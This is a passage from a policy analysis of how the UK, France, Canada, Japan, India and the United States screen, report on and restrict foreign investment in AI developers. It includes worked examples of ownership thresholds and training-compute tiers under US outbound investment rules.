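| EU Regulation 2026/1386 | AI technologies, as part of a common minimum | Yes by the heading; the detailed entry may be narrower | In force; applies from 17 January 2028 |
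| Germany | Self-optimising AI products that can serve cyberattacks, disinformation or repressive surveillance | Arguable | In force since 2021 |
| France | AI research and development intended for a listed sensitive activity | Arguable; yes with, for example, a defence contract | In force |
| Canada, 2024 amendments | Not yet published | Probably, if AI is listed without limits | Passed; awaiting regulations |

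### The example deal in London, Paris and Toronto

Suppose the state-owned fund pays the same $2 billion for 4% of a lab in each city, with non-voting shares and an observer seat.

The fund has no duty to notify the British government. British law counts non-voting shares, but the fund's 4% is far below the threshold of more than 25%. The fund would have to spend over $12.5 billion on a lab worth $50 billion before the AI definition mattered. The government may still examine a deal outside the listed sectors or below the threshold if it gives the investor material influence over the company's policy, but an observer who cannot vote is weak evidence of such influence. The Act also gives the government a separate power over assets, which could cover the licence and the weights (see the section on technology licences).

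The share purchase would not need authorisation in France either, but for a different reason. The French test is based on voting rights, and the fund has none. Even if the lab were a defence contractor and all its work were on the French list, no authorisation would be needed unless a side agreement gave the fund control.

Toronto is the only one of the three where the answer may soon change. Today the fund does not have to notify the government, because it is far from control, but the government could open a security review of the purchase. A minority investor can file voluntarily, according to Mondaq's guide for foreign investors. JD Supra's *Increased Investment Canada Act Review Thresholds Announced for 2026* says a filing starts a 45-day period in which the government must decide whether to open a review. If the investor doesn't file, the government can start a review up to five years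 after closing, according to BLG. A state-owned buyer of AI shares would have good reason to file.

Once the pending amendments take effect, the fund would probably have to notify before closing if the list includes AI. The observer sees board papers, and the fund's affiliate receives the weights. Regulations that do not yet exist will determine whether an observer seat counts as a governance right and whether the affiliate's licence counts as access gained through the investment.

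So on the equity alone, the European thresholds decide the outcome before anyone reaches the definition of AI.

### Stakes in Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, a French developer, shows how much foreign capital can enter a lab below those thresholds. Samsung, the South Korean electronics company, led a €3 billion funding round in September 2026. FrenchWeb's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) calculates that the investors in the round together bought less than 14.3% of the company. Samsung supplied only part of the money, so the stake it bought in this round was well below 25%.

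Clubic's *Mistral AI, championne française de l'IA* reports that the American fund Andreessen Horowitz took about 7% of Mistral in earlier rounds, and that the state-backed funds Sanabil of Saudi Arabia and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi also hold shares. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought 11% in 2025 for €1.3 billion. As an EU company, ASML would need French authorisation only if it sought control of Mistral. Its finance director said the aim was to use Mistral's models across ASML's products, so ASML wanted the technology as well as a return.

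French screening files are confidential, so the lack of public reports of a review of Mistral's investors is only weak evidence that none took place. Based on share percentages alone, no investor named in these accounts would have needed authorisation as a new shareholder. An investor might have needed it if the shareholder agreements gave it a form of control.

In April 2026 the Toronto developer Cohere agreed to acquire Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that had already given up building ever-larger language models. This takeover, by contrast, had state backing. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reported that the German and Canadian governments both supported the deal, that it valued the combined company at about $20 billion, and that regulators still had to approve it. A Canadian company's purchase of an entire German company far exceeds the German thresholds, so the ministry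 could review it even if Aleph Alpha fell outside the AI entry.

Germany then used another instrument, a state shareholding. In November 2026 its finance ministry approved the purchase of a stake in Cohere that carries extensive special rights, for a symbolic one euro, according to *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*, which cites *Der Spiegel*. A government spokesman said the company had promised to strengthen Germany's competitiveness in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. Berlin is also considering a larger stake. Canada plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026).

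A government that owns a share with special rights does not need a legal definition of AI. It can also negotiate terms that a screening authority could not easily impose after a deal has closed. The promises made public so far cover jobs and investment, but not who may copy the model weights.

A rule based on percentages would not cover the one-euro stake. Canada's pending rule is based on the rights an investor gains, so a foreign state that buys governance rights in a Canadian AI developer might have to notify Ottawa first, regardless of the price or how friendly the two countries are.

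### How wide to draw the definition

A narrow list is predictable, but a list based on uses becomes outdated quickly. In 2021 it was reasonable to separate companies that built face recognition from companies that built translation software, but a general-purpose model can do both with the same weights. Amending Britain's list is also slow. A government report found room for improvement in December 2024, the consultation opened seven months later, and the government responded in March 2026, with legislation still to follow. Labs may release several generations of models in that time.

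A broad list, by contrast, covers too many firms. Gowling WLG reports that the Canadian budget puts the share of Canadian firms using AI at 19.2% in 2026, up from 6.1% in 2024. A definition that covered use as well as development would therefore reach almost one firm in five, most of them of no interest to a security service. Each would have to pay for a filing and wait before a sale, and officials would have to find the few important cases among many more filings. British respondents complained that even a draft that left out off-the-shelf tools was too broad.

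The British government responds that screening places little burden on most investors and that it clears most deals within 30 working days. It has also been less generous to other sectors. For example, it refused requests to narrow the definition of semiconductor activities because semiconductors have military uses and many other critical technologies depend on them. The same could be said of general-purpose AI models, but most companies involved with AI are customers, and ministers could exclude them without exempting any developer.

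Investors worry about delays across borders as well as within one country, because a lab with subsidiaries in several EU countries may need clearance in each. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026) says the new rules may make it harder to stagger those filings. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) describes common procedures and timelines, and a filter that sends only high-risk cases into the EU's cooperation system. An investor may face more filings in 2028 but find each one easier to plan.

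The computing threshold that some British respondents wanted is the most predictable option, because a lab knows how much computing power it used to train a model. American rules on outbound investment already use such thresholds. But methods improve, so a model trained next year with less computing power may match one that is above the threshold today, especially if it is distilled from a stronger model. A threshold also needs regular revision, which the British experience suggests takes more than a year.

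For frontier developers, the ownership threshold is the more promising thing to change. There are so few of these companies that a government could require notice of any foreign stake carrying the rights that CFIUS looks for, such as an observer seat, and receive only a handful of extra filings. Investors would object that even a venture round that looks passive would then need a lawyer's opinion, which is a real cost for a start-up but a small one for a lab raising billions. The rule would be much harder to defend if it covered every firm that modifies an AI system.

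## Ownership reports filed after the money has moved

Lowering an ownership threshold lets officials review more foreign stakes before closing, but the investors must wait for an answer. A government can instead let most deals close and require a report afterwards. The report usually names the investor and the company and gives the date, the price and the percentage bought. It may go to a central bank, a finance ministry, a securities regulator or a statistics office. Some of these offices can act on the report, while others may use it only to compile totals.

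Japan and India run both systems side by side and sort each deal into one or the other.

### Japan: permission in designated sectors, a report elsewhere

Foreign investment in Japan is "free in principle" under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA), as the Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) puts it, but foreign investors must notify the government before investing in designated sectors. According to Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026), the Ministry of Finance runs the system with the ministry responsible for the target's industry, and deals outside the designated sectors may need only a report after closing.

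Japan requires foreign investors in designated sectors to notify the government before buying 1% or more of a listed company's shares or votes, a threshold it cut from 10% in 2020. For an unlisted company, the requirement starts at a single share. The investor must then wait 30 days, though officials often shorten the wait for harmless deals and can extend it to five months. The designated sectors are defined by industry category and have included software development and information processing since 2019. A developer of general-purpose models almost certainly falls within them, so Japan avoids most of the disputes over the legal definition of AI that arise under the British and German lists.

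Many investors can use an exemption if they stay off the board, do not propose selling the sensitive business, and do not seek access to its non-public technology. Regulated financial institutions get the widest exemption, and Clifford Chance (2026) expected them to keep it after this year's reform except when they indirectly acquire a majority. State-owned investors generally get none unless the ministry has accredited them. In 2025 Japan tightened the exemption for investors whose risk profile resembles that of a foreign government, according to its Ministry of Finance.

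Investors in companies outside the designated sectors report through the Bank of Japan within 45 days of the deal, generally once they hold 10%. Exempt investors in designated sectors may have to report smaller stakes, starting at 1%.

The approval process has become a heavy burden for the ministries. Chambers, a legal publisher, says prior notifications have risen significantly because Japan kept adding sectors to the list and began to require notification for acts such as consenting to the election of a director. A government council reported on this problem and five others in January 2026. According to the Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the bill that followed addressed the other five but left out the proposal to limit the scope of prior notification.

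Parliament passed that bill on 29 May 2026. It takes effect before 5 June 2027, on a date the Cabinet sets, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FDI Regulations in Japan and Interagency Oversight Akin to US CFIUS* (2026). The bill also gives a legal basis to a multi-ministry screening committee modelled on CFIUS.

For deals that require a report but no prior notification, the largest change is that authorities will be able to investigate some of them afterward and impose remedies. A report on an investment in an undesignated sector, until now mostly a record, can therefore also lead to an investigation. In *Japan Passes Major Reform of Foreign Investment Screening Regime Under FEFTA* (2026), Orrick expects authorities to use this power mainly on higher-risk investors, within limits that regulations have yet to set. Japan.co.jp (2026) says the remedies could include forced disposal of shares, and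 cites a Reuters report that the proposals allowed retrospective review for up to five years.

According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the reform will also cover the acquisition of 50% or more of the votes in an overseas company with qualifying Japanese investments, as well as some votes to appoint that company's directors. An investor that offers conditions to address security concerns must include them in its notification and amend the filing if they change.

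If the lab in the example deal were Japanese and unlisted, the state-owned fund would therefore have to notify before buying its 4%, even though the shares carry no votes. The same filing could include a promise to keep the weights in Japan.

### India: the central bank's form and the neighbours' rule

India requires prior approval for some foreign investments, depending on the sector and the investor's country, and calls this the "government route". Other deals take the "automatic route", which needs no approval, and the Indian company reports the share issue to the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, within 30 days. The form covers the investor, the price and the shareholdings before and after the deal. A sale of existing shares between a resident and a foreigner must be reported within 60 days.

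India allows full foreign ownership of software companies on the automatic route and has no separate entry for AI developers. A Gulf state fund could therefore buy 4% or all of an Indian lab without prior approval, and the government would learn of it from a report a month later.

Different rules apply to investors from countries that share a land border with India, including China. Under an April 2020 notice known as Press Note 3, all their investments needed government approval. So did those of any investor whose "beneficial owner", the person who ultimately owns or controls the investor, came from one of these countries. The notice set no ownership threshold or test of control. Banks and advisers took the most cautious reading, and venture capital deals stalled, according to a legal note on Mondaq (2026). Even listed multinationals often had to trace their ultimate individual owners, according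 to the law firm CMS.

The government revised the rule on 15 March 2026. It adopted the definition of beneficial owner from India's anti-money-laundering rules and moved investors in which beneficial owners from neighbouring countries hold up to 10% without control to the automatic route. A Singapore fund in which a Chinese partner holds 8% without control can now buy into an Indian lab without approval, but a Chinese company buying directly still needs it. The revision took effect through an amendment to India's foreign exchange rules.

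The revised text in the industry department's press note (DPIIT, 2026) also creates a reporting requirement for investors that do not need approval but have "any direct or indirect ownership" by a citizen or entity of a neighbouring country. There is no minimum, so the requirement would cover the Singapore fund even if its Chinese partner held 0.1%. According to Rediff's *DPIIT notifies changes in FDI norms for China* (2026), the companies receiving the money report to the department, and approval becomes necessary if a later transfer gives an existing foreign holding a beneficial owner from a neighbouring country.

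This division of labour is sensible because officials spend their time on investors that a neighbour controls or substantially owns, and only collect the names of the rest. Konark Bhandari, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, questions whether the benefits will appear and whether the government has weighed the risks (Bhandari 2026). These doubts are reasonable in the case of an AI lab, because a partner with 8% of a fund may still learn things from the fund's manager, and the ownership report doesn't cover what the manager passes on.

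### American filings that name owners

The nearest American equivalent of the Indian form is the BE-13 survey, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). It applies when a foreign investor acquires at least 10% of the votes in an American business, sets up a new one, or expands one it already has. The American company must file within 45 days, whether or not BEA has written to it. The current rule (Federal Register, 2025) took effect in October 2025 and raised the limit for reporting a deal on a short form from $3 million to $40 million.

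BEA expects about 3,417 reports a year, nearly ten times the number of filings CFIUS handled in 2025. It expects each report to take 0.6 hours on average, or about 2,000 hours in total. Wilful failure to comply can be a crime.

CFIUS can't use the survey data, though. The survey statute allows only statistical and analytical uses, and BEA may not give another agency access for tax, investigative or regulatory purposes. The public can't obtain a company's report through a freedom of information request either. These limits give companies a reason to answer candidly, but they also mean that a BEA statistician could see from a report that a hostile state had acquired 12% of a lab's votes and have no lawful way to pass the file to an investigator.

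Securities filings are public. An investor that acquires more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares must disclose its identity, its holding and, on the longer form, its source of funds and its intentions. The longer form is due within five business days, and many passive investors may file a shorter one later. Investors in a private lab whose shares are not registered do not have to file these reports. When such a lab raises money, it normally files a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission that gives the amount and the number of investors but not their names.

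A company going public must name its larger voting shareholders in its prospectus. That list can omit investors who hold only non-voting shares, however much of the company they own.

Treasury has meanwhile ended most reporting through a third channel. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, which individuals owned or controlled them. The original rule covered about 32 million companies (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Treasury exempted all domestic companies on an interim basis in March 2025 and permanently in August 2026. The rule still covers about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in an American state, which report only their non-American owners.

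FinCEN will also delete the data it already holds on domestic companies and American individuals. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent called the change a victory for small businesses and said it would not compromise national security.

For AI developers, the loss is smaller than the figures suggest. The 2021 law already exempted large operating companies, so a frontier lab would have reported nothing about itself. The law was useful because it covered the shells that buy a lab's shares, but they had to name only people who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them. A Delaware company that a foreign investor sets up to hold shares in a lab now counts as domestic and files nothing, even if the investor owns all of it.

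### New York's register of frontier developers

New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier AI developers to disclose their owners. The duty is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, published as New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes large frontier developers as those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

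A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. Listing past owners is unusual, and it is useful because it would reveal a foreign holder that sold just before the filing. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%, so a lab that goes public would stop reporting nearly all of its shareholders to New York.

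The developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. A new 5% holder would presumably count as a material change, but the section sets no number of days for the update. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue at which the duty applies. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, which is a stronger sanction than the fine.

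Developers send their ownership lists to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It may also be free to publish their owners, since lawmakers would hardly have needed to exclude contact details if they had meant to publish only names. The section does not say so outright, and it gives the office no power to block or reverse an investment.

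| American filing | Who files | What triggers it | Deadline | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BE-13 survey | The American company | A foreign investor reaches 10% of the votes | 45 days after closing | BEA, for statistics |
| Large-holder filing | The investor | More than 5% of a registered class of voting shares | Five business days; later for many passive investors | Anyone |
| Beneficial ownership report | Foreign companies registered in a US state | Registration | 30 days after registration | FinCEN and agencies it admits |
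| RAISE Act statement | Large frontier developers | A 5% owner, or 50% if publicly traded | 1 January 2027, then on renewal | New York's regulator; publication of owners is unsettled |

The fund's shares in the example deal would not get it named in any of the four reports. The fund has no votes, so the first two do not apply, and its 4% stake is below New York's 5% threshold. It would report to FinCEN only if it registered to do business in an American state.

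### Known foreign holders of four labs

Official filings name so few owners that a list of foreign holders has to come mainly from company announcements and news reports. "Foreign" in the table means non-French for Mistral and non-American for the other three.

| Developer | Foreign holder | Date and size on record | Current percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | About 11% at the end of 2025, by its own announcement | Not found after later funding rounds |
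| OpenAI | MGX (UAE) | Joined the October 2024 round | Not found |
| Anthropic | Mubadala, through an affiliate (UAE) | Agreed in March 2024 to buy about $500 million of shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX | Not found |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Joined the September 2025 round | Not found |
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | Co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026 | Not found |
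| Anthropic | MGX (UAE) | Joined the February 2026 round; stake larger since | Not found |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Qatari and Omani state funds, MGX | December 2024; Qatar and MGX invested again in the round announced in early 2026 | Not found, now in SpaceX shares |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | $3 billion, announced February 2026 | Not found, now in SpaceX shares |
| Mistral | ASML (Netherlands) | 11% for €1.3 billion, 2025 | Not found after the 2026 round |
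| Mistral | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | About 7%, from earlier rounds | Not found |
| Mistral | Samsung (South Korea) | Led the €3 billion round of September 2026, in which all investors together bought less than 14.3% | Not found |
| Mistral | Sanabil (Saudi Arabia), Mubadala (UAE) | Hold shares; dates and sizes not found | Not found |

The best ownership percentages come from SoftBank and ASML, which are listed companies and have to explain large investments to their shareholders. State funds publish far less. Mubadala's purchase is a partial exception because the seller was FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to put the sale before a court.

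The stake sizes in the table may also be out of date, because investors sell shares privately between rounds and each new round dilutes earlier investors. Most of the rights attached to these stakes are unpublished, and so are the names of most investors in the American venture funds that hold much of the remaining stock. Some of those investors will be foreign.

### The investor behind the vehicle

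A special-purpose vehicle is a company or partnership formed to hold one investment. If twenty people want shares in a lab that will accept only one new shareholder, they can put their money into a vehicle that buys the shares, and the lab's register then lists the vehicle. A fund of funds, which invests in other funds, adds another layer. An investor with 30% of a vehicle that owns 2% of a lab has an indirect interest of 0.6%, which is below every percentage in the American filings above.

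Exemptions further limit what these reports reveal. BEA exempts private funds that own less than 10% of any operating business, and FinCEN exempts vehicles formed in the United States. Bisanz and colleagues point out that a foreign pooled vehicle registered in a US state need not report any beneficial owner if everyone who controls it is American. A Chinese investor who supplies most of the money but has no say in running the vehicle would not be reported.

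A Delaware lawsuit documents one such arrangement at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Leo Group, a Chinese company, had agreed in 2021 to put $50 million into a vehicle run by Tomales Bay Capital, an American investment firm, to buy SpaceX shares. Leo, which is listed in Shenzhen, disclosed the investment to its shareholders, and Chinese media reported it. SpaceX objected, Tomales Bay cancelled Leo's participation, and Leo sued. Without the lawsuit, the public would know little about how the arrangement worked.

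A Chinese disclosure was thus the first to expose the investor. A private Chinese company in Leo's place would have had no public shareholders to inform. The case is also evidence that a company can police its own shareholder register once it learns who is behind a vehicle, and labs have an interest in doing so. In August 2025 OpenAI publicly warned investors about vehicles that offer exposure to its shares without its consent. But a lab that wants to keep its investors happy may prefer not to ask a good fund manager for the names of everyone behind the fund.

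India's new report targets this problem by starting from the investor's own owners and setting no minimum percentage. It still relies on each fund knowing and declaring its partners, and false declarations can't be detected until somebody checks them.

### What a late report is good for

Reporting takes little enough effort that the requirement can apply to everyone. A company can complete BEA's short form in 36 minutes and doesn't have to wait for a response. By contrast, Japan's experience suggests that a broad duty to seek approval brings ministries many filings they don't want, and India's first version of the neighbours' rule delayed investors with only trivial Chinese connections.

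Taken together, reports can also reveal patterns that don't appear in a single case file. An official approving one of MGX's purchases sees a minority investor in one company, but reports on all the American labs MGX has invested in can show that one state-linked investor may be receiving documents from several competitors. Reports over time can show a holder adding a percentage point in each round, or the same manager's vehicles investing under different names. The record is also useful years later if a fund's ownership changes or a friendly government becomes hostile.

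These benefits depend on an agency with the power to act being allowed to use the reports. CFIUS has that power but cannot see the BEA reports that would help it find deals to review. Japan already collects such reports and is now adding the power to act on them. Congress could easily improve the American arrangement for frontier labs, without changing the survey law, by requiring the few companies concerned to send CFIUS an annual list of foreign holders, their rights and the owners of any vehicles above a low threshold. Investors would object to the loss of privacy, particularly if the list became public, but New York is about to ask for some of this information anyway.

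Any reporting deadline after closing is too late for model weights. In the example deal, the affiliate could have its copy on the day of closing, so the report would have to arrive before then, early enough for an official to read it and tell the parties to wait.

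## What American investors may fund abroad

Since 2 January 2025, the American outbound investment programme has banned some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies and required reports of others. The Treasury runs it under regulations known as Part 850.

The programme began with an August 2023 executive order. According to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the order was concerned partly with the "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment and help companies succeed. A well-known venture fund brings management advice, prestige and introductions to recruits and other investors, and a Chinese lab with few experienced managers may value these more than the money.

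### Who must comply, and for which deals

Part 850 applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States (Dechert, *The Outbound Investment Net Widens*, 2026). These people and companies must also report certain deals by foreign companies they control, and try to prevent those companies from making prohibited deals. An American partner in a Singapore fund may not knowingly direct the fund into a deal the partner could not lawfully make alone.

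The rules cover purchases of shares, convertible notes and warrants, loans with equity-like rights, joint ventures, new business operations, and some stakes in foreign funds. The target must be a company that does a covered type of work and has ties to China, Hong Kong or Macau. A company has such ties if it is headquartered, incorporated or mainly does business there, or if Chinese owners together hold at least 50% of it. Part 850 sets no general minimum transaction size.

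The government does not approve deals beforehand. Investors decide for themselves, after what the regulation calls a reasonable and diligent inquiry, whether the law prohibits a deal, requires a notice or does neither. They count as knowing a fact if they actually know it, are aware that it is highly probable, or have reason to know it, so avoiding awkward questions gives them little protection. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations to Take Effect on January 2, 2025* (2024), a target's refusal to give contractual assurances is a warning sign that can help create a presumption of knowledge.

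### The three tiers for AI

Part 850 classifies Chinese AI developers by the purpose of their systems and the amount of computation used to train them. The thresholds below come from the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*.

| Tier | Use of the AI system | Training computation | Investor's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Designed only for, or intended for, military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | Do not invest |
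| Notifiable | Designed for one of those uses but not only for it; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | More than 10²³ operations | Notify Treasury within 30 days after completion |
| Free | Anything else | 10²³ operations or fewer | None |

A system needs to meet only one of the tests in a row, and if it falls into both tiers, the stricter one applies. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Processing the token takes about two of these operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

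Suppose a Beijing lab trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so an American fund may not invest even if the lab plans only to sell a writing assistant.

A smaller lab trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The fund may invest if the lab doesn't intend the model for any of the prohibited uses, but it must notify Treasury.

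If a Shanghai start-up trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens to help schoolchildren with homework, the training takes 8.4 × 10²² operations. This is just under the lower threshold, so an American fund could invest in the start-up without filing a notice. The fund would have to file one if the same model were intended to control warehouse robots, and the investment would be prohibited if the model were intended for mass surveillance.

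An investor who learns only after closing that a deal was notifiable has 30 days from that discovery to file a notice. The notice goes to an office that can act on it, unlike responses to the BE-13 survey.

### About 100 notices and one fine

Treasury received about 100 notices in the programme's first 21 months, fewer than five a month. They came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors. The total covers both chips and AI, and Treasury has not said how many notices concerned AI.

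The number might be low because American investors had mostly left these sectors, because lawyers found that many deals were outside the rules, or because some investors did not file. Treasury has proved one failure to file, which it found through its own monitoring. In April 2025 a Chinese fund owned by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up accelerator Plug and Play, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. In October 2026 Treasury announced a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the programme's first penalty.

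Treasury did not say which provision made the deal notifiable, but Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) points to the entry on robot control. The investment itself was apparently lawful, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Amidi paid more than twice the value of the stake for not reporting the deal.

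### From three tiers to a ban

Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025. The Act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies the programme covers and required Treasury to set up a programme to find unreported deals. Its changes take effect only through new regulations, which Treasury must issue by 13 March 2027, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

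Treasury proposed those regulations, as a new Part 851, on 22 October 2026, with comments due on 7 December. Part 850 governs every deal until a final rule takes effect, and the new rule would not apply retroactively.

Part 851 would prohibit covered investment in any covered company that develops an AI system. The draft would remove the computing thresholds, end-use tests and notice tier for AI. It uses the term "super intelligence" for these systems because an executive order of September 2026 requires it, but the definition includes ordinary generative models, AI-enabled industrial robots and the software that lets a model act as an agent and carry out a task in many steps.

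The definition of a developer is just as broad. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that it would include a company that "enhances or extends the capability" of another firm's model. It might also include a holding company that only gives strategic direction to an affiliate's AI work. The only express exception is for a company that uses an off-the-shelf system strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes. A Chinese shipping firm could adapt a purchased chatbot to answer its own employees' questions without becoming a developer, but would probably become one if it sold the adapted version.

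Holland & Knight concludes that the ban would probably reach most companies based in China that have an AI-enabled product. Congress did not require a ban this broad; the Act lets Treasury set technical parameters for both prohibited and notifiable AI. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that Treasury's choice of a complete ban will draw substantial comment.

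### Exceptions, countries, knowledge and penalties

The proposal would keep most of the exceptions for passive investment and add a few. Americans could still, for example:

- buy publicly traded securities and shares in registered funds;
- commit up to $2 million to a pooled fund as a limited partner, or more with a binding promise that the fund will not use their money for prohibited deals;
- buy out all of a company's covered Chinese holders;
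- meet binding capital commitments that predate the rule.

Investors would lose the exceptions for securities and funds if they received a board seat or other rights beyond standard minority protections. This condition follows from the order's concern with advice and influence, which passive shareholders do not give a company.

A new exception for deals of up to $50,000 over 12 months would not apply to AI. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the rule would apply only to investments above that sum, but the exception covers only notifiable deals, and no AI deals would remain notifiable. Treasury could also exempt individual deals in the national interest, with conditions.

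The Act would add Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the list of countries. It also names Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, though Treasury says that government no longer exists. Sanctions already block most American investment in the first four countries, so China remains the main target in practice.

The tests for a Chinese connection would also become stricter. A company could have its principal place of business wherever its managers direct its activities, and could have more than one. A company that a Chinese person directs or controls, by contract or otherwise, would also be covered, regardless of how much of it that person owned.

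The knowledge standard would stay much the same, except that officials would also consider whether the investor took account of information Treasury had given it about the target. Investors could ask Treasury whether a deal is prohibited, but only once a binding document set out the material terms, so a fund would have to negotiate most of a deal before learning whether officials thought it legal. Treasury could decline to answer, and its answer would not bind Treasury or a court.

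Civil penalties could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a deal the size of Amidi's, twice the value is $184,956, so the fixed sum would be the maximum. The draft regulations drop the language on criminal penalties, according to a second commentary in the National Law Review (2026). Treasury could also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake. But if the investor sells it to someone else, the Chinese company keeps the investor's original payment and whatever it learned from the investor.

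### Benchmark's investment in Manus

In spring 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. The start-up's AI agent, which researches topics and builds software with little supervision, ran on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that Treasury asked Benchmark whether the new rules covered the deal and, if not, why not.

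Benchmark's lawyers gave two reasons why US outbound investment rules did not cover its investment in Manus. The first was that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds products on existing models without training its own, although Manus did fine-tune some of them. The second was that Manus was not Chinese, because its parent company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China.

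Neither argument is certain to succeed under Part 850. Incorporating in the Cayman Islands does not exempt a company whose main place of business is in China or whose Chinese owners hold at least half of it, and Semafor did not report the ownership stakes. The regulation's definition of an AI system includes an application that runs on a model, so Manus was probably developing one. LexBlog describes an exception for internal, non-commercial fine-tuning, similar to the one Part 851 would keep, but Manus was selling its agent to customers.

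The outcome then depends on the tier. Manus's general-purpose agent was not obviously meant for any of the listed uses, so only training computation matters. The threshold refers to the computing power that trained the system, without specifying who did the training. Suppose Manus fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. That takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a twentieth of the notice threshold, so if only Manus's own training counts, Benchmark's $75 million investment was allowed without notice. If the training of the underlying model also counts, a product that runs on Anthropic's Claude probably exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the investment was prohibited.

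Under Part 851, Manus would count as a developer however little model training it did, because an agent built on another firm's model extends what that model can do. The argument that Manus is a Cayman company would also be weaker, because managers working from China could make it a Chinese company. If its tie to China were established, Benchmark would have needed a national-interest exemption to invest.

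Treasury announced no penalty against Benchmark before fining Amidi, and has not published a conclusion about the deal. Manus moved to Singapore after the inquiry, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*. Meta later tried to buy Manus, which drew in the Chinese authorities (see the section on China). Under Part 851, such a move would help a new investor only if it removed Chinese control and management as well as the Chinese address.

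Semafor's reporter thought that $75 million was too little to do much in AI research, but that officials should still have examined the deal. Neither version of the rule would make such a review routine. Under Part 850, the investor's lawyers decide whether officials hear of a deal, while Part 851 would forbid this one regardless of what the money was for.

### Can a threshold still identify an advanced model?

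Treasury said it abandoned the tiers because "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models" and because end uses have become harder to isolate.

DeepSeek's V3 model is good evidence for the claim about thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the estimate above, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level at which Part 850 prohibits investment. The reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 caused some American share prices to fall sharply in early 2025. An American fund could have invested in DeepSeek that year and reported the investment a month later, provided the lab did not intend a prohibited use.

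Computation thresholds also miss distilled models and gains from letting a model reason longer when it answers a question. The end-use tests fit general-purpose models as poorly as Britain's 2021 list of uses does, and a developer's intentions can change after the investor has paid.

Still, a combination of measures might work even if no single one does. Treasury could lower the prohibition to 10²⁴ operations, which would have covered V3, and add a test based on performance. A threshold can also be useful for exempting plainly weak models, even if it doesn't identify the most advanced ones. This works reasonably well for companies that train their own models from scratch, but badly for companies like Manus, which build on other companies' models. If only their own training counts, nearly all of them are exempt, but if the underlying model counts, even a booking assistant for dentists can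 exceed the limit for a frontier lab.

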